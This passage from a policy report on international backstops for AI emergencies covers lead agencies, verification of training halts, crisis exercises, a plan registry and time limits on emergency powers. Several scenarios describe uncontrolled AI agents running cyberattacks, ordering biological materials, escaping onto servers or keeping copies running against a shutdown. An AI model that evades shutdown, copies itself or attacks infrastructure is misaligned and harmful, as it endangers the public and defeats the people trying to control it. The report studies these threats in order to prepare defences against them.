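| Extend existing bodies | Good for health and nuclear events, patchy for cyber | Each body sees only its own type of harm | Existing teams and stockpiles | No power over AI developers |
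| One AI body | Good, once countries join | Best | Has to build its own | Only if a treaty grants the power |
| Network of national centres | Fast among members | Depends on how much members share | Staff on loan from other members | Each member gives the order under its own law |

The network with a secretariat looks like the best starting point, mainly because only national centres could carry out a halt. It also needs written arrangements with the existing bodies, because it could trace an AI agent but couldn't do work such as vaccination. Countries without a centre should be able to receive warnings without joining. The secretariat might also provide a channel to China if Beijing preferred to deal with an office outside Washington.

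### When an outbreak and a cyberattack coincide

Suppose hospitals in two countries report an unknown and severe pneumonia. The next day an attacker locks the hospitals' records, and police find signs that one group used AI models for both attacks. Several organisations would have reason to get involved. WHO coordinates the international response to outbreaks whatever their cause. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, and Interpol helps police forces work together. Each country's cyber agency defends its own hospitals. An AI body or network would also claim a role, because models may have been used in both attacks.

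The lead should go to the body that handles whatever harm would continue if the AI system were switched off immediately. Here the infection would keep spreading, so WHO should lead. The AI network would ask developers to cut off the attackers' accounts and preserve records of the models' responses to the attackers. The cyber agencies would restore the hospitals' computer systems, but WHO should set the order of repairs, because nobody can track where the disease is spreading without laboratory results and patient records.

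The answer changes if an uncontrolled agent is running the cyberattack and still trying to order biological materials. Stopping the agent would prevent further harm of both kinds, so the AI network should lead until it has stopped the agent and then hand over to WHO. If governments had only extended the existing bodies, nobody would have the job of stopping the agent. If they had created a single AI body, it and WHO might both claim to lead the whole response unless their founding rules settled who should.

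International organisations with overlapping mandates already have a joint plan for radiation emergencies. The IAEA coordinates the plan, which sets out what each organisation does, including who gives medical advice and who forecasts the weather. A similar plan for AI emergencies could fit in a few pages. The lead body could not command the others, which would keep their own legal duties, but the plan could require every organisation to work from one shared account of the facts.

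Even with a good plan, WHO might have no ready way to get an American developer's records, because the United States left WHO in January 2026. Another member of the AI network, such as Britain, would have to agree beforehand to pass such records on.

### Agreeing to halt together

Some proposals would have governments halt AI development itself, not just stop one dangerous system. Barnett and Scher want countries to build the capacity for such a halt now and later use it together. The proposal depends on verification, because no government would stop for long while a rival continued in secret.

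Computing power is the easiest thing to check. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^25 operations, about half the estimated total for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A specialised chip of that generation can do about 10^15 operations a second, but training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. The time to reach the limit is therefore

days = 10^25 / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

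A site with 1,000 such chips would reach the limit in about 290 days, but one with 10,000 would reach it in 29, so inspectors would have to visit a large site more often than once a month. The IAEA uses similar reasoning for nuclear material and aims to detect within a month the diversion of enough separated plutonium for a bomb.

Finding the sites is harder. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, which shows up in a power company's records. A thousand chips draw 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, and better training methods need fewer operations, so any fixed limit would weaken every year. Inspectors could also use records of chip sales, seals on network cables and interviews with staff, but they can't tell from a power meter whether a site is doing a banned training run or running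 a chatbot for customers.

The strongest argument against a halt is that inspectors might need to look inside the machines to tell training from ordinary use. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors either. A country that was behind could also abuse the agreement by exaggerating an incident to stop the leader. A halt that outlasted the danger would delay useful medical and scientific work.

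The politics are unpromising as well. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the threats to better relations. Supporters of a halt can reply that attitudes may change quickly after a disaster, and that nobody will be able to count chips or train inspectors in the week that follows. Even people who oppose a halt today therefore have a good reason to develop verification methods now.

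A short joint pause is much easier to verify. Suppose two governments agreed to stop their largest training runs for 72 hours after an alert both had confirmed. A government that cheated with a hidden 10,000-chip site would complete only about 10^24 operations in that time, a tenth of the limit in the example. Cheating would gain so little that neither side would need inspectors inside the other's data centres, and power records and a statement from each developer might be enough. The pause should end automatically unless both governments renew it, so that neither could use it to hold the other back. Three days is too short to investigate a serious loss of control, but it would give both countries time to search their own systems for copies of the model without new training making the problem worse.

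## Rehearsing the response and limiting emergency powers

Two governments could agree on a 72-hour pause and discover during the emergency that nobody has the phone number of the person who can stop the largest training run. There are four main ways to find such faults beforehand. In a *document review*, auditors read the plans, laws and contracts. In a *tabletop exercise*, officials talk through a fictional crisis. In a *live drill*, staff carry out the response on real or replica equipment. An *unannounced test* is a live drill held without warning the staff.

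| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Missing legal powers, or two agencies that each expect the other to lead | Whether anyone can carry out the plan |
| Tabletop exercise | Disputes about who decides, and facts that leaders lack | Slow or broken systems, because participants only describe what they would do |
| Live drill | How long a shutdown takes and whether the fallback works | Ordinary nights, because everyone has prepared |
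| Unannounced test | Whether somebody answers, and how soon | Measures too harmful to rehearse, such as a power cut |

Document reviews take few resources and are worth doing first. The Future Society, for example, works with American federal and state officials to stress-test how existing AI laws would handle a national security crisis. But reviews can miss delays that a live test would reveal. A review of Services Australia would have found a security mailbox and a daily routine for reading it, which sounds adequate, but a test email sent in the evening would have shown how long a warning could go unread.

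Unannounced tests can show that staff don't perform as written procedures require. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got fake weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. But a single pass doesn't prove much, since a duty desk that mishandles one call in ten will still pass five tests in a row 59% of the time (0.9^5). The chance that such a desk passes every test falls below 5% only after 29 tests, which would take about seven months at one a week.

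Tests can also cause accidents. On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American air-defence command. Checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The article recommends labels that stay attached to fictional reports and time limits on exercise permissions. A backstop needs both, because a duty officer who mistakes a drill for an emergency could switch off a hospital's software.

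### Preparedness on paper

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics, using 140 questions answered mostly from published documents. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain came second. Both then had far more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries with lower scores. Several early studies found that high-scoring countries reported more deaths. A large study in *The Lancet* in 2022 found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates, but infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other.

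Part of the early result came from poor data. Rich countries have older populations and count deaths more completely. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped to create the index, compared its scores with age-adjusted estimates of excess deaths. Higher scores now went with lower mortality, so the index has some value for comparing many countries. But the United States, which it ranked first, still did much worse than its score predicted. The country's high overall score hid its rank of 175th for access to health care, which was a warning sign.

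Exercises gave more specific warnings than the index, but governments didn't always act on them. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in *Cygnus*, a three-day British rehearsal of a flu pandemic. The report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. One concern was whether care homes and home-care services could look after patients whom hospitals needed to discharge. By June 2020 the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. It published the report that October, after a newspaper had leaked it.

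The American exercise *Crimson Contagion* ran from January to August 2019 and involved 12 states and many federal agencies. Its scenario was a flu virus from China that would kill 586,000 Americans. A draft report in October described confusion over which agency was in charge and shortages of protective equipment, and both problems recurred in 2020. The exercise is weaker evidence of neglect than Cygnus, because officials had only about three months after the report before the pandemic began.

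Both exercises also rehearsed the response to flu. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) acknowledges that Britain had based its worst-case pandemic scenario on flu, and says planners now cover all five routes of transmission. Britain has since held *Exercise Pegasus*, a pandemic simulation with thousands of participants. The UK government's *everyone has a role to play in building our national resilience* calls it the biggest exercise in the country's history. How the government handles its findings matters more than its size. The public inquiry into COVID-19 recommended publishing the findings of such exercises within three months, which would at least let outsiders see how many lessons had not been acted on.

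### AI crisis exercises

In June 2024 more than 50 experts from governments and companies spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Virginia on the first US federal exercise for an AI incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The organisers did not disclose the scenario.

RAND has published more about its own exercises, two-hour discussions in which participants play senior officials. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a pandemic, and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers foreign exploitation of domestic unrest. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) worked with Britain's AI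 Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila on a European series, reported in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

| Exercise | Participants | Scenario | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, four runs from spring 2025 | 50 current or former officials and analysts | A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents. | Players needed to know who was responsible, which systems to disconnect and how |
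| Viral Uplift, ten runs, published April 2026 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons | Players gave top priority to biological surveillance and early warning |
| Societal Warfare, seven runs, June 2025 to April 2026 | Former federal officials and others | China exploits American anger about AI, then attacks AI infrastructure | Attribution was slow, and state officials lacked clear contact with federal agencies |
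| European series, three runs, published July 2026 | 15–20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional state-backed model. A rival then appears that anyone can download. | Players debated whether they faced a crisis at all, and had to rely on the developer's own risk assessment |

The Robot Insurgency players favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue agent was responsible. Smith and colleagues list measures that players considered worthwhile whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A backstop institution could draft the orders for these measures now.

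Players wanted faster attribution, which is less surprising because the designers withheld the attacker's identity until halfway through. The gaps players found on their own side are more informative. In every run they asked whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of vulnerable systems at all, and they had no good list of what to unplug. But two thirds of the 50 participants were analysts, and in one run nine of the 12 were junior analysts, so the exercises give only limited evidence of how real ministers would behave.

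None of these discussions could measure whether an order would work. NATO's *Cyber Coalition 2026*, which ended in early December, came closer to doing so. Over seven days, some 1,800 soldiers and civilians defended digital copies of their own countries' systems against NATO hackers playing the enemy. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that one of Ireland's two teams was in trouble for perhaps 10 or 15 minutes before it regained control. However, AI was "oddly peripheral" to the event. A similar exercise for a backstop could have a developer, a cloud company and a hospital suspend a test model while a red team (specialists playing the attacker) tries to keep copies running. It could also split the evidence between two companies, as happened after the Hugging Face attack, and measure how long they take to compare it.

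Finance leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed in October to rehearse AI-driven cyberattacks and use the results to revise their manuals, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. AI companies also run private exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that these deal partly with how to educate Congress after a major incident. Governments can learn from the private exercises only if the companies share what went wrong.

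Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* quotes a security researcher who complains that many participants end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with nothing measurable at the end. Organisers can avoid this by setting targets beforehand, such as reaching the developer's engineer in 30 minutes and getting a minister's decision in two hours. Each failure then needs a named person responsible for fixing it, a budget and a deadline, and the next exercise should begin by repeating the steps that failed.

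### The Scenario Response Registry

Exercises work better if participants bring their real plans. Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry* to collect these plans and compare them before a crisis. It would work in five steps:

1. **Choosing scenarios.** An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of possible crises and the rules for judging plans. A public authority maintains the registry.
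2. **Filing plans.** Frontier developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each submit "if-then" plans. A plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has committed. All plans use a standard format and carry a date.
3. **Finding gaps.** The registry's staff compare the plans, flag gaps and overlaps, and suggest changes. The scenarios could be public while the plans stay restricted.
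4. **Rewarding and penalising.** Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company that ignored its own trigger would forfeit a bond or insurance. Scores would also affect how often auditors visit and how much capital the company must hold.
5. **Updating.** Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios and revised plans.

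The comparison in the third step is the most valuable part. Suppose a developer promises to request the suspension of the servers running an escaped agent within an hour, and a cloud company promises to act on such requests within four. A hospital that uses the same servers needs 12 hours' notice to switch to its fallback. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they leave the hospital without a working system for at least seven hours.

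Companies have reasons to resist filing plans besides the loss of flexibility that Mengesha describes. A filed plan could help an attacker who stole it or a plaintiff who obtained it in court. Restricting access would only partly address the risk of theft, because the registry would hold every organisation's weaknesses in one place.

The penalties could also encourage bad plans. If a company loses money only when it ignores its declared trigger, it can set the trigger so high that nothing would meet it. The panel should therefore set minimum triggers. The bond must also be large enough to deter companies from ignoring them. Suppose a three-day suspension would cost a developer $150 million in sales, and officials have a 50% chance of noticing if the developer fails to suspend. The bond would then need to exceed $300 million for ignoring the trigger to cost more, on average, than suspending.

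Scoring plans by quality would encourage the empty filings that Mengesha fears, because a company could earn lighter regulation with a well-written plan alone. The pandemic index had a similar weakness. Basing rewards on performance would be safer. An inspector could pick one promise at random, such as suspending a customer's access within an hour, and ask the company to carry it out that afternoon on a test account.

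Mengesha thinks the registry could start with only a set of scenarios, some willing organisations, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises, and that an imperfect version now is better than a perfect one later. This is persuasive for a voluntary pilot, because comparing even a few plans can reveal a mismatch, but a voluntary registry would miss the developer that least wants to take part.

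### Keeping emergency powers temporary

A backstop that works well in exercises has powers that a government could misuse. The simplest protection is a time limit, but a renewable limit can easily fail, as it has in the United States. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. By mid-2025, presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the Act, and nearly 50 were still in force. The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979.

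These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because most of the emergencies are legal grounds for foreign sanctions and have little effect at home. France is a closer comparison. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency that could last 12 days without parliament's approval. Parliament extended it six times, and it lasted almost two years. Just before it ended, parliament put versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. In a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found that democratic decline was 75% more likely under a state of emergency. This may be partly because countries already in trouble declare more emergencies.

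In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring larger and larger majorities to renew a state of emergency. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months, 60% for another two, 70% for two more, and 80% for every two months after that. After about six months, just over a fifth of legislators could therefore end it. In the United States, by contrast, Congress may need a supermajority to end an emergency, because the president can veto the law ending it and an override takes two thirds of both houses. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border but failed to override his vetoes.

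French voting records suggest that Ackerman's rule should require a percentage of all members rather than of those voting. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6 and the sixth by 137 to 13. The sixth would pass an 80% test of votes cast, because 91% were in favour, but only 24% of the Assembly's 577 members voted for it. Applying the test to the whole membership would have ended the emergency, or at least forced more supporters to turn up.

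Two months is too long to wait between votes on an order that keeps hospitals from using an AI model. If the executive acted alone for the first week and legislators then voted on renewal every two weeks, the 80% rule would begin after seven weeks. But a minority friendly to the developer could then end the emergency powers while dormant copies of a hostile system remained. Legislators can reduce this danger by putting lasting measures, such as monitoring and quarantine of infected machines, into ordinary law. They will also need practice at judging such cases. Members and staff of two US House committees recently simulated AI-backed attacks on ports and railways during a Taiwan crisis, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. Britain could consider renewal rules in its forthcoming review of the Civil Contingencies Act, on which the Cabinet Office has invited views.

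#### Courts and inquiries

Courts can stop an unlawful order, but usually not in time. President Truman seized most American steel mills on 8 April 1952. A district court ruled against him after three weeks and the Supreme Court after eight. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so even a ruling as fast as the district court's would have come after it ended. A backstop law could require a hearing within three days. If the court missed that deadline, the order should stay in force, because the release of a dangerous system may be impossible to undo. But the government should start paying for customers' losses.

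Judges also need the underlying evidence. In 1944, the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast after government lawyers withheld intelligence that contradicted the army's claims. In an AI case, a judge should see the logs in private and have help from a technical expert who works for neither the government nor the developer.

The government can't tell the public everything during an emergency, because details of a flaw could help attackers, but it can still publish a short notice of what it ordered, under which law, why, and when the order expires. A full inquiry can follow. Canada's Emergencies Act requires one to begin within 60 days of an emergency's end and report to Parliament within 360. After the government used the Act against truck protests for nine days in February 2022, the inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal standard, though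 a federal judge later concluded that it hadn't. Because the law required the inquiry, ministers had to explain their decision even if they wanted to move on.

### When the government will not act

All these limits are designed for a government that is too eager to use its powers. The European exercises explored how a government might be too reluctant. Shamir and colleagues report that the state had funded and publicly backed the developer of FlowGPT, so restricting the model meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset.

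Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* recommends designing AI laws so that they still work when the executive doesn't cooperate. Its main example is the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An employee who suffered retaliation after reporting a danger would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department didn't make a final decision within 180 days. The Clean Water Act provides a precedent by letting citizens sue a polluter if the government doesn't act within 60 days of their notice.

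A backstop needs deadlines measured in hours. Officials may avoid deciding, so the rule suggested earlier lets panel members or the head of the cyber agency demand a written decision within 12 hours. If no decision came by then, the panel could order companies to preserve evidence and could warn possible victims itself. After another 12 hours, two thirds of its members could suspend outside access to the model. Shutting down networks or power would still need the head of government's approval.

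A signed refusal would stop the clock, but a court and a legislative committee should receive it immediately. A hostile department could still issue a quick, poorly reasoned refusal, a weakness Asterisk concedes in the whistleblower bill. The refusal would at least be on record, but someone outside the executive would need enough technical knowledge to challenge it. Asterisk suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995, and giving technical help to state attorneys general. Spreading authority this way can also slow a government that is trying to act well, which is a good reason to give outsiders authority only over measures that are easy to reverse.

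### A checklist for judging a backstop

A legislator or journalist could check most of the signs below within a few weeks. A proposed backstop has no record to check, so its designers should be able to point to the clause or budget line that would prevent each failure.

| What the backstop needs | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Somebody reads urgent reports at any hour | A test report sent on a Saturday night gets no answer within an hour |
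| Developers report near misses and internal incidents | Officials learned of the last serious incident from the press |
| One official can declare an emergency, and a deputy can stand in | Two agencies give different names for that official |
| Officials must answer a demand for a decision | A deadline passed with neither an order nor a signed refusal |
| The law covers internal tests as well as released models | The institution's lawyers can't name the provision that would let it halt one |
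| Developers can stop every copy of a model | No developer has timed a full shutdown in the past year |
| Somebody else can stop the model if the developer can't | The data-centre owner has never practised doing so |
| Essential services have a working fallback | A hospital has never run on its fallback for a full shift |
| Other countries can receive and act on a warning | The last test message abroad went unanswered |
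| Exercises lead to repairs | The same fault appears in two exercises in a row |
| Filed plans are real | A company can't carry out a randomly chosen promise in the time it stated |
| Emergency orders end | Officials renewed an order without new evidence or a vote |
| Courts can intervene in time | The first hearing took place after the order had expired |
| The public learns what happened | A year after an emergency, no inquiry has reported |
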